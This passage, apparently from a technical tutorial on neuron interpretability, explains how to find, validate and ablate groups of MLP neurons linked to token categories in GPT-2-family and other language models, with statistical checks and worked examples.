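Vocabulary projection can be hard to interpret when a neuron promotes several unrelated sets of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* splits each weight vector into directions with high kurtosis, called vocabulary channels. The researchers removed one channel at a time from neurons' write vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then had the model turn the remaining vector into words. This made the removed channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent and other channels' tokens slightly more frequent. But an active neuron writes all of its output channels, even if the text matches only one of the things it detects. A number group may therefore also promote tokens unrelated to numbers.

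A large contribution can also have little effect on the model's predictions. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes the roles of 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Five of them are nearly always active, and together they promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. On the 11% of tokens where Balogh studied them, these five account for 54% of the output by size. Yet setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.2%. Ten others, which mainly suppress wrong candidates, account for 23% of the output, but removing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

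Balogh's results come from one small model and Wikipedia text, but they are a warning for anyone looking for groups of neurons that produce commas. The five neurons would score well in a comparison of commas with the whole vocabulary, even though the neurons promote common tokens in general. Comparing commas with other common tokens, such as "the" and "and", would reveal this.

A link with a class of words may also fail under closer testing. Balogh's companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), describes patterns of active and inactive neurons in the same layer. In one pattern, where just one of eight selected neurons is active, function words such as determiners and conjunctions are 41 times overrepresented. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports a similar link in GPT-2 Medium, using a switch trained to decide when a simpler calculation could replace an MLP layer. The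 switch's direction correlated with function words at 0.18 to 0.62. But in a test on 50,000 tokens, 13 properties, including part of speech and frequency, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much a token needed the full layer, in any of the three layers reported.

### Where readers and writers lie

Neurons that read particular tokens tend to lie in early layers, and neurons that write them in later ones:

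| Role | Models | Usual location |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the token just read | GPT-2 Medium | first two layers |
| Respond to the token before it | GPT-2 Medium | layers 4–6 of 24 |
| Detect one to five particular tokens | OPT | first half |
| Promote a set of tokens | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | second half, with a peak about 85% of the way through |
| Suppress a set of tokens | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | last few layers |

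The last two rows draw on both Gurnee and colleagues and Lad and colleagues. Lad and colleagues also tested whether groups of these late neurons predict a token better than single neurons do. They trained classifiers on GPT-2 XL's activations to tell whether the next token was "ing". Classifiers using several neurons did better than those using one, and groups of prediction neurons were sometimes more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

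Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-describe activations as a few active features, show a similar pattern. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features from two Gemma 2 models two scores. The reading score measures how well a feature's vocabulary projection matches the tokens it responds to, and the writing score measures how well that projection matches the tokens the feature promotes when amplified. Features in the first half of the layers mostly scored well on reading, and those in the last third mostly scored well on writing. Few features scored well on both.

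Amplifying a group does not always show whether it reads a token or produces it. In one example from Arad and colleagues, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". Amplifying a group that reads commas might likewise make the model produce numbers.

A label such as "tokens beginning with b" should say whether it refers to the token a group reads or the token it produces, since it could describe either. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to tokens beginning with a particular letter, while *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports 114 features in a model's final layer that raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens according to their first letter.

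Late neurons can also read a prediction that earlier layers have formed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input weights with their write vectors in 12 gated models. The two tended to point the same way in early and middle layers, so that neurons strengthened what they detected, but in opposite directions in the last layers. A late neuron may therefore become active because the model is about to predict a number, and then reduce that number's logit.

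Input weights alone can thus give the wrong sign for a neuron's effect on a token. Davies (2025) used them in *Flash Interpretability* to find neurons for "dog" and "California" in Llama-3.1-8B. Fixing the "dog" neuron at a high positive value raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9. The "California" neuron, in the last layer, instead raised the probability of "California" at strongly negative values. It may be one of the late neurons that remove what they detect, although the sign of its gate could also explain the result.

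None of these studies covers DistilGPT2, but they suggest how to interpret Alammar's groups. The number clusters come from layer 4, about four-fifths of the way through the model, a depth at which larger models have many prediction neurons. The factors for pronouns and verbs come from layer 0, where neurons are more likely to respond to the token just read. The number factor for the whole model probably mixes neurons that respond to commas with neurons that promote numbers. Applying both tests to each layer separately would help separate the two.

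## Checking that a group is not an accident of the text or the settings

If a group disappears when the researcher changes the random seed, it hardly matters whether its neurons respond to commas or produce numbers. K-means and NMF return as many groups as the user requests, even from noise, and accidental groups are likely when the text is short. In Alammar's counting text, for example, the model produces a number at three of five steps. There are ten ways to choose three steps from five, so if 500 neurons were each active at three random steps, about 50 would be active at exactly the steps that produce numbers. They would look like number neurons, and k-means could put them in one cluster.

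### Other starting values

The cheapest check is to run the same method on the same activations from different starting values and compare the lists of neurons. (In Ecco, this means changing the fixed seed in the code.) A simple measure of agreement between two groups A and B is their overlap divided by their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The numerator is the number of neurons in both groups, and the denominator is the number in at least one. J is 1 for identical groups and 0 for groups with no neuron in common. Sajjad and colleagues also describe using this measure to compare the sentences that activate a neuron with the sentences that contain a concept.

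In the six-neuron example, where N5 was tied between two clusters, the two k-means results agree as follows:

| | Second run: N1, N2 | Second run: N3, N4, N5, N6 |
|---|---|---|
| First run: N1, N2, N5 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| First run: N3, N4, N6 | 0 | 3/4 |

The table also shows which clusters correspond. Group numbers can't be used for this because the methods assign them arbitrarily, and factor 1 in one run may be factor 4 in the next. To match factors, the researcher can compare the 100 neurons with the largest weights in each.

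Large groups overlap a good deal by chance. Alammar's number and comma factors have an overlap of 4,365 / 9,626 = 0.45, although they are supposed to be different groups. Random sets of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 0.22, compared with only about 0.003 for two random sets of 100 neurons from DistilGPT2. An overlap of 0.45 between two runs is therefore weak evidence for a group of 5,000 neurons but strong evidence for a group of 100.

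Liu ran Louvain 100 times with different seeds and kept the division with the highest modularity. This is a sensible way to find a good division, but it doesn't test stability, because it doesn't measure how much the 100 divisions differed. Even perfect agreement would only rule out dependence on the seed, because a group that reflects a peculiarity of the text would also appear in every run.

### Other numbers of groups

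Suppose a factorisation with ten factors includes one for numbers, with 100 neurons. With twelve factors, the closest match has 95 neurons, 80 of them from the original group. The two groups contain 115 distinct neurons in total, so the overlap is 80 / 115 = 0.70, and most of the original group is still together. With twenty factors, the group might split into two halves of 50. Each half would have an overlap of only 0.5 with the original, even though no neuron has moved to an unrelated group.

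The researcher has to look at the tokens. A split into years and list numbers would be informative, but a split into early and late numbers, like the one Alammar found, may only reflect their position in the text. The same check applies to the scaling of the neurons, the choice of layers and the cutoff for membership. A group that appears at only one of twenty settings may be an accident, and readers can judge this only if the researcher reports all the settings tried.

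### New text and other contexts

A researcher can test a group on new text in two ways. One is to group the neurons again and calculate the overlap with the old group. The other is to keep the old group and measure whether it is still more active for its category. A group can pass the second test and fail the first, for example if the new text contains so many other patterns that the method uses its factors for those instead. Sajjad and colleagues classify Alammar's factorisation as a "local" method, meaning that it describes neurons in a particular example and may not reflect their role in a large collection of text.

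Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that labeling a unit from a single source of text can be misleading. They ran about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two Wikipedia datasets and online novels through BERT, and picked out the ten sentences with the highest values for each unit they examined. For unit 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia datasets described events and began with a date, while those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each of these sources suggested a clear label for the unit, but the three labels were unrelated.

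Unit 221 was not unusual, since the units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single units, 82% of the sets for random mixtures of units, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit is meaningful. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, these patterns appear because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. They attribute the differences between sources to each source occupying a different region.

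In any one source, 23–30% of the pairs of units and words showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the unit's value increased. Only 1.9% showed such a trend in all four sources, but this is far more than chance, which would produce about 1.7% in a single source and almost none in all four. Some relationships therefore hold across different kinds of text, but most of those found in one source do not.

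The units in this study were the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a whole sentence, so the figures may not apply to MLP neurons in GPT-2. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote a particular next token should behave more consistently. Each of its sets of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether each part alone would have led to the same label.

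A more demanding test is to look for a matching group in other models that differ only in their random seeds, such as the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another, so the researcher has to match groups by their activity on the same tokens rather than by which neurons they contain.

### Shuffled activations

To find out what the method returns when there are no real groups, the researcher can shuffle the values in each neuron's row of the activation matrix separately. Each neuron keeps its average, spread and number of strong activations, but any remaining tendency to be active at the same tokens as another neuron is accidental. The researcher then groups the shuffled matrix with the same settings and calculates the same score as for the real matrix, such as the factorisation error.

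If b of B shuffled matrices score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the photographs because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The same mistake is easy to make when matching groups of neurons to token categories. Ten groups and twenty categories give 200 comparisons, and about ten would pass a 5% test by chance. One remedy is to record the best of the 200 matches in each shuffled matrix and compare the best match in the real matrix with those.

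It is easy for a grouping to beat a full shuffle. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shuffled residual-stream activations from four models, recorded at the token where each model settles whether to refuse a request. The real activations had only 4–8% as many effective dimensions as the shuffled ones. With correlations this strong, many groupings would pass, including one that only reflects position.

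A stricter shuffle preserves the suspected artefact, such as an effect of position in the text. With many texts of equal length, the researcher can swap a neuron's values between texts while keeping each value at its original position. This breaks up groups that depend on the tokens but not groups that depend on position, provided that the texts have different tokens at the same positions.

Another comparison uses a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several methods that produce plausible explanations for such models. An untrained network receives the same vector for every comma, apart from the position vector, so some of its neurons will probably respond to commas consistently. A comma group in DistilGPT2 may therefore have little to do with training. A group that covers "7", "12" and "1837" would be stronger evidence of training, since the random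 vectors for these tokens are unrelated.

Learned features also need to be compared with random baselines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some components fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

### Groups that only look like token categories

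Some artefacts pass several of these checks because they reflect real regularities in the model, only not the ones in the label.

A first-token group peaks sharply in the first column and has almost no activity afterwards, whatever the first word is. Alammar found one in several texts, and research on a related effect suggests that position is the cause. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that tokens in the second half of a text directed 56% of their attention to the first position, averaged over most of the later layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Erasing the first token's vector left 99.7% of this attention, but replacing the first position's vector with the second position's left only 3%. DistilGPT2 was trained to imitate this model, so its first-token group probably has the same cause.

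Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. In each model, at least 98% of the tokens produced extreme values in the residual stream at that position, but they rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and line breaks can produce similar values, so a group that seems to follow punctuation but also peaks at the first token may reflect these extreme values rather than punctuation itself.

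In models that add a special start token to every text, the token matters as well as the position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved this token to position 16 and found unusually strong attention both there and at the first position. These effects are another reason to leave the first column out of the grouping. As a similar precaution, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) leaves the first position unchanged when switching neurons off.

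**Position.** A positional group has the same pattern of activity in unrelated texts, for example high for the first 100 tokens and low afterwards. *Neurons in Large Language Models* detects such neurons by their mutual information with position:

I = (1/T) Σ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

The sum runs over the T positions, fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the average of fₚ over all positions. The study treats a neuron as positional if I is above 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is active 70% of the time in the first half of the positions and 30% in the second has an I of 0.08, while one with 60% and 40% has an I of 0.02. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten positional neurons divide the whole range of positions between them.

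For a list of numbers, it is easier to put unrelated text of different lengths in front of the list. A group that responds to the end of the list should then activate at a later position, while a group that responds to position 40 should still activate at position 40.

Some groups contain just the neurons with the highest average activations. Their activity hardly differs between categories, and they overlap heavily with a list of the model's most active neurons. Cosine similarity can create such groups because it compares neurons' activations without subtracting their averages. For example, two neurons with activations of (1, 2, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 because they share a baseline, but their correlation is zero because they do not rise and fall together.

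A frequency group is active for either rare or common words, whatever their type. It can be mistaken for a group for names or technical terms, since these are often rare. Comparing tokens of similar frequency reveals the mistake, as with Stolfo and colleagues' token frequency neurons.

Labels based on a few of the strongest activations may be unreliable, because those activations may not be typical and people differ in how readily they see patterns in them. One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

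A label is more convincing if it predicts activity in examples that weren't used to choose it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons from their top examples, then use each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. For neurons in an ordinary transformer, the predictions were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a transformer in which only a few neurons can be active at once, they were right 86.6% of the time, so the test can detect good labels when they exist.

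### Do neurons for rare tokens form a group?

Two studies of rare tokens seem to disagree about whether the neurons involved form a group. In *Emergent Specialization* (May 2025), Liu, Wang and Li looked for neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 25,088 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's error changed on rare tokens, which they defined as correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia-410M, 1.7% of the layer's neurons had an exceptionally strong influence, with some making rare tokens more likely and others less likely.

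The researchers concluded that these neurons form a coordinated subnetwork. The average cosine similarity was 0.41 within each of the two kinds, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. The rare-token neurons also needed fewer principal components to describe their activity, 49% of the number of neurons instead of 56%. The paper's appendix gives correlations for groups of 50 neurons, and these are much less striking:

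| Model | Neurons that boost rare tokens | Neurons that suppress them | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, the rare-token neurons are hardly more correlated than random ones, if at all, so their high cosine similarity may come mostly from a shared baseline. Liu and colleagues also describe the rare-token neurons as avoiding joint activity with other neurons, but the correlations between the two groups are practically zero, ranging from −0.004 to 0.006. Small correlations can still add up in a large group. If 50 neurons with equal variance have an average correlation of 0.036, the variance of their sum is 2.8 times what it would be if they were independent. The results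 for Pythia and GPT-2 XL are therefore some evidence of coordination, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the cosine similarities.

In the second study, from September, Liu found no distinct clusters of such neurons in GPT-2 XL. Liu linked neurons only if their activations over 1,000 contexts had a correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1, and compared them with 100 random groups of the same size. Liu also tested Pythia-410M, where modularity was 0.05 and 0.03 for the two kinds of rare-token neurons and 0.04 for random neurons. The p-values for the two models ranged from 0.42 to 0.84. A second clustering method gave a similar result. Liu matched rare and common tokens by length, part of speech and position in the sentence, which reduces the risk that the neurons respond to one of these rather than to rarity.

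The two results are compatible because the May study tested whether rare-token neurons are active together more than random neurons are, while the September study tested whether rare-token neurons divide into smaller groups. A perfectly unified group would not show clusters. For example, four neurons with equally strong links to one another have a modularity of 0 as a single cluster and −0.17 as two pairs. Testing whether rare-token neurons form one module within the layer would require a graph that also includes the layer's other neurons. The cutoff of 0.1 is another limitation, because it may remove most of the weak links that the May study reported.

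*Distributed Specialization*, a later paper by the same three researchers, combines the two findings and describes the neurons as coordinated but spread out. "Spread out" refers to their positions in the graph, since the order of neurons within a layer has no meaning. The paper links neurons by mutual information and defines rare tokens more strictly. Modularity is 0.27–0.39 for the rare-token neurons and 0.15–0.19 for random ones, but the difference is statistically significant in only one of five models. For GPT-2 XL, the new settings raised the modularity of random groups from 0.09 to 0.18, so a modularity score means little without a random comparison at the same settings. The rare-token neurons scored higher than random ones in all five models, which also makes "no clusters" a less secure conclusion than the September study suggested.

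### What to report about a group

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the target of an explanation, its uncertainty, the comparisons with random alternatives and the scope of the claim. For a group of neurons that goes with a type of token, the minimum is:

- the model, the layers, the sources and length of the text, and any positions left out;
- the scaling, the method, the number of groups and the cutoff for membership, with a list of the neurons and their weights;
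- the overlap between runs with other starting values, other numbers of groups and other texts, next to the overlap expected by chance;
- the group's activity for its category and for other tokens of similar frequency and position, in text that played no part in finding or labelling the group;
- the result for shuffled activations, with the number of shuffles and the number of groups and categories compared;
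- whether the label refers to the token read or the token produced, and whether the evidence concerns only the group's activity or also its effect on the output.

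## Switching a group off, keeping only it, or amplifying it

A group can be stable and well labelled and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, the researcher changes the group's activations while the model runs and compares the new predictions with the normal ones. There are three ways to do this:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
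| Ablation | replaces the group's activations | Does the model need the group? |
| Keeping only the group | replaces the activations of all other neurons | Is the group enough? |
| Amplification | increases the group's activations | Can the group push the output towards its category? |

Switching neurons off and keeping only those neurons can lead to different conclusions about their importance. For example, the strongest of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B restored most of the normal prediction by itself, yet the model did almost as well without it.

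### One formula for the three interventions

An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, so replacing each activation aᵢ in a group with another value cᵢ changes the output to

MLP(h) − Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ) vᵢ,

where the sum runs over the group's neurons. To keep only the group, the researcher sums over the neurons outside it instead. For amplification, cᵢ is larger than aᵢ. Setting cᵢ = 2aᵢ adds the group's whole output a second time.

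In the toy model with two neurons, neuron A had an activation of 1.95 and a write vector of (1, −1). Replacing the activation with zero subtracts (1.95, −1.95) from the residual stream. If the neuron's average activation is 0.5, replacing the activation with that average subtracts only (1.45, −1.45).

Doubling a neuron's activation has no effect when the activation is zero, so to affect the output in text where the group is inactive, the researcher can set each neuron to a fixed high value, such as its average activation before tokens of the category. If the group spans several layers, aᵢ must be the activation in the modified run, because changes in early layers alter the activations in later ones.

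### What to put in place of an activation

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary for the model. In the six-neuron example, N5 has an activation of 2 at every token, so it carries no information about numbers or commas. Setting it to zero still removes a constant that later layers may depend on, whereas replacing it with its average changes nothing.

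A neuron's average activation depends on the text used to compute it. N1 has an activation of 4 at numbers and 0 at commas, so its average over the counting text is 2. Fixing N1 at 2 only halves its activation at numbers, and also makes it active at commas, where it is normally 0. An average from text without numbers, or from varied text where numbers are rare, works better.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages activations over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. It leaves the first position alone because the activation there is the same for every text. At the last position of the longest text, the "average" comes only from that text, so it preserves the information that the ablation should remove.

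A third option, resampling, replaces the neurons' values with their values from another text. This keeps each neuron within its normal range but brings in information from the other text, which may also contain a number at that point. The result also depends on which text is drawn, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these options by replacing a random half of the neurons in attention layers. The figures show how often each model's top prediction was correct:

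| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 60% |
| Most common value | 45% | 51% |
| Average | 42% | 50% |
| Zero | 42% | 48% |
| Values from other input | 26–30% | 18–27% |

The other input consisted of random characters, random tokens or text generated by a model, which may partly explain why resampling did so much damage. Values from ordinary text would probably do less damage. The neurons were also not MLP neurons, which have less symmetrical values because of their activation function.

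The replacement value matters most when the researcher keeps only a group. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the design of GPT-2 Small and looked for the components that carried each prediction. A component was either an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. Oskin first replaced these components and then, in a second test, replaced everything else:

| Replacement | Prediction changed after replacing the components | Prediction survived after keeping only them |
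|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Average | 74% | 5% |
| Values from other input | 75% | 3% |

Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it goes on to predict. Setting everything except the chosen components to zero removes this effect, which is why zero looks best in the second test, largely regardless of which components were chosen.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They compare two matched prompts, such as a true and a false statement, in which a neuron has activations a and a′. For the first prompt, a replacement value c corresponds to a "dose" of

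λ = (2c − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its normal activation, 0 if it is set to the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts, and −1 if it is set to its activation on the other prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 before a number and 2 before a word. The midpoint is 2.5, so zero ablation on the number prompt gives a dose of −5, five times as far from the midpoint as the activation on the word prompt. Replacing the activation with its average over balanced text gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for pairs of prompts with similar activations.

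When switching off a group of neurons linked to a token category, a sensible first choice is to replace each neuron's activation with its average over text without that category. Repeating the test with zero and with resampled activations shows whether the conclusion depends on the replacement value.

### What to measure

The most direct measure for a category C is the total probability of its tokens,

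P(C) = Σ p(t),

where the sum runs over every token t in the category. A probability is safer than a raw logit. Removing components shortens the residual stream, and the rescaling before the logits can then raise all of them together. When Oskin used raw logits to measure removals in OpenAI's GPT-2, the effect came out with the wrong sign. Oskin therefore subtracted the logit of the strongest competing token, which cancels any shift common to all tokens.

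The researcher also has to measure the loss on tokens that aren't numbers. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Otherwise, any group that damages the model's predictions in general would look like a number group. Both runs should use the same fixed text, because if the modified model writes its own continuation, the runs soon contain different tokens and their positions are no longer comparable.

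Here is an invented result for a number group:

| | Loss on numbers | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Number group ablated | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Matched random groups ablated, average | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Ablating the number group raises the loss on numbers by 1.4, which reduces the typical probability of the correct number from 22% to 6%. The loss on other tokens rises by only 0.1. Ablating the random groups raises both losses by 0.1, so the damage to numbers comes from the choice of neurons.

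A random group is a fair comparison only if removing it disturbs the model about as much as removing the group being tested. It should therefore have the same number of neurons in each layer and similar activation strength. One way to match strength is to choose neurons with similar values of |aᵢ − cᵢ| times the length of the write vector. With 100 such groups, the researcher can use the same p-value formula as for shuffled activations.

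Strongly active components tend to affect many tokens at once. Oskin removed 16 components and divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in other logits. The ratio was 5.1 for components chosen by their contribution to the prediction and 3.0 for those chosen by the size of their activation. Clustering and factorisation start from activations, so the groups they find are also likely to affect many tokens.

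When a group is large, there may be no suitable neurons left to use as a control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested a group of 443 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it. Ablating the group removed 97.1% of the model's advantage on repeated text, while ablating this control removed 90.5%. A control drawn only from the other heads, without matching layers, removed just 2.9%. The first control overlapped too much with the group to be a good comparison, and the second also differed from the group in how its heads were distributed across layers.

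### What keeping only a group can establish

A test that keeps only one group also needs a comparison in which nothing is kept. In Oskin's model, the token embedding alone produced the normal prediction in 12% of cases. Oskin set these aside and searched for the smallest set of components that would reproduce each remaining prediction. The median set had eight components out of 46,080. Eight random components reproduced none of the 115 predictions tested.

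These small sets are not unique. Searches from two different starting points found sets with an overlap of 0.31, and in a fifth of cases the two sets shared no components. A group can therefore be enough for a prediction without being the one the model mainly relies on.

Whether a group is "enough" also depends on what else the researcher leaves in place. Oskin replaced both neurons and attention channels, but only at the position of the prediction, so the model processed the rest of the text as usual. When Shilov and colleagues tested the "an" neurons, they replaced only MLP neurons and left the attention layers running. A number group that passes such a test may still depend on attention to find the previous number in the list.

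### Overlapping groups

Ablation is harder to interpret when groups share neurons, because removing one group also removes part of another. In the six-neuron example, N1, N2 and N5 have weights in the number factor, but N5 is just as active at commas. If ablating all three made commas less likely, N5 alone could be the cause.

When two factors overlap, a researcher can ablate the shared neurons separately from those in only one factor. Alammar's two factors share 4,365 neurons. If ablating the neurons found only in the number factor affects only numbers, and ablating the shared ones affects both numbers and commas, the overlap explains any damage to commas from ablating the whole number factor.

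Another way is to subtract only the factor's share of each activation:

cᵢ = aᵢ − wᵢ s,

where wᵢ is the neuron's weight in the factor and s is the factor's strength at that token. For the number factor, N5's activation then falls from 2 to 0 at numbers and stays at 2 at commas. However, this intervention by design does nothing where the factor is inactive. Little damage at those positions is therefore no evidence that the neurons themselves have a specific role.

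### Compensation by later layers

Even a group with no overlap can look less important than it is. Oskin added up the removed components' contributions to the predicted token's logit and found that removing them lowered the logit by only 42–50% of that sum. The remaining components changed their output and made up the difference, which researchers call self-repair.

Removing a group can lower the logits of the tokens it promotes by less than the group had added. One possible explanation is that backup neurons switch on when the group is removed. Another is that some later neurons always cancel part of the group's effect and have less to cancel once it is gone. Suppose a group raises the logits of number tokens by 2 relative to other tokens, and a later neuron cancels half of whatever the group adds, leaving a net effect of 1. Removing the group also removes the cancellation, so the relative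 logits fall by 1 instead of 2, although no backup neuron has switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the dose for these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, most chosen because their write vectors favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong".

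If the later units were backups, they should have stayed at their normal level until the signal became weak enough and then switched on. Instead, between doses of 1 and −1, their contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ.

Here b is the unit's contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope of its response to the dose. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, meaning they pushed more towards the correct answer as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at the doses in between fairly well.

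The experiment covers a single task at a single position, and the researchers chose units with readable write vectors. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a task that involves choosing the right name. Of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect, seven followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. This shows that self-repair can happen without backup neurons, though it doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

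To estimate how much later layers compensate for the loss of a number group, the researcher can run the ablation twice, first letting those layers respond and then holding their outputs at the values from the normal run. The second run isolates the group's direct effect on the logits. If the drop is much larger in the second run, later layers are compensating, and if it is much smaller, the group works mainly through those layers.

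### Amplifying the neurons for weekdays

The closest test of a token category comes from Shafran and colleagues, who had found factors for the seven days of the week. They divided the neurons into a base shared by all seven factors and the neurons exclusive to each day. They then gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one set at a time and recorded how the logits of the seven names changed:

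| Amplified neurons | Change for the day itself | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared base raised all seven logits, by 4.7 (Sunday) to 6.0 (Friday). Amplifying each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raised Sunday by 0.7. Wednesday is next to Thursday, and Saturday and Sunday make up the weekend, so the exclusive neurons may carry some information about related days.

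The result for Tuesday is stronger than its small increase suggests. Its neurons raised "Tuesday" by 0.5 and lowered "Monday" by 3.3, so the ratio of the probability of "Tuesday" to that of "Monday" rose by a factor of about 45 (e^3.8).

This kind of comparison isn't possible for the shared base, because the table contains only weekday names. Adding month names and some common words would show whether the base favours weekdays in particular. The table also has no row for random neurons amplified by the same amount, although they would be unlikely to raise the right day all seven times.

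After "I think that", a weekday is possible but not especially likely, so the experiment shows that these neurons can push the model towards a weekday, but not that they are necessary for the model to write "Tuesday" after "Monday and". Testing this would require ablating Tuesday's exclusive neurons in such sentences and checking whether "Tuesday" loses more probability than the other days.

In a separate test, Shafran and colleagues adjusted the strength of amplification until the model's predictions differed from normal by a set KL divergence, and tried seven levels of divergence. This makes groups comparable even if their neurons have very different activations. They also amplified each factor in the opposite direction, since some factors suppress their concept.

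### Functional networks

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested both switching groups off and keeping only selected groups. They are a different team from the one that studied rare tokens. They found the groups using independent component analysis, a method borrowed from brain imaging, and called them "functional networks", meaning sets of units that are active together.

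Their units are the numbers in the MLP layers' output vectors, not the hidden neurons discussed so far. GPT-2 has 768 of them in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. Each one is a sum of contributions from all 3,072 hidden neurons in its layer, so removing it removes one entry from every neuron's write vector.

The researchers trained GPT-2 further on several tasks, including AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic. Masking ten networks, with fewer than 2% of the units, did far more damage than masking a random 15%:

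| Task | Normal | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (SST-2) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Sentences with the same meaning (MRPC) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The damage did not depend on a network's size. On AG News, masking one network of 36 units reduced accuracy to 0.57, almost as much as masking all ten, while masking a network of 72 units reduced it only to 0.85. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366, but together they cover fewer than 185 distinct units, so many units belong to several networks.

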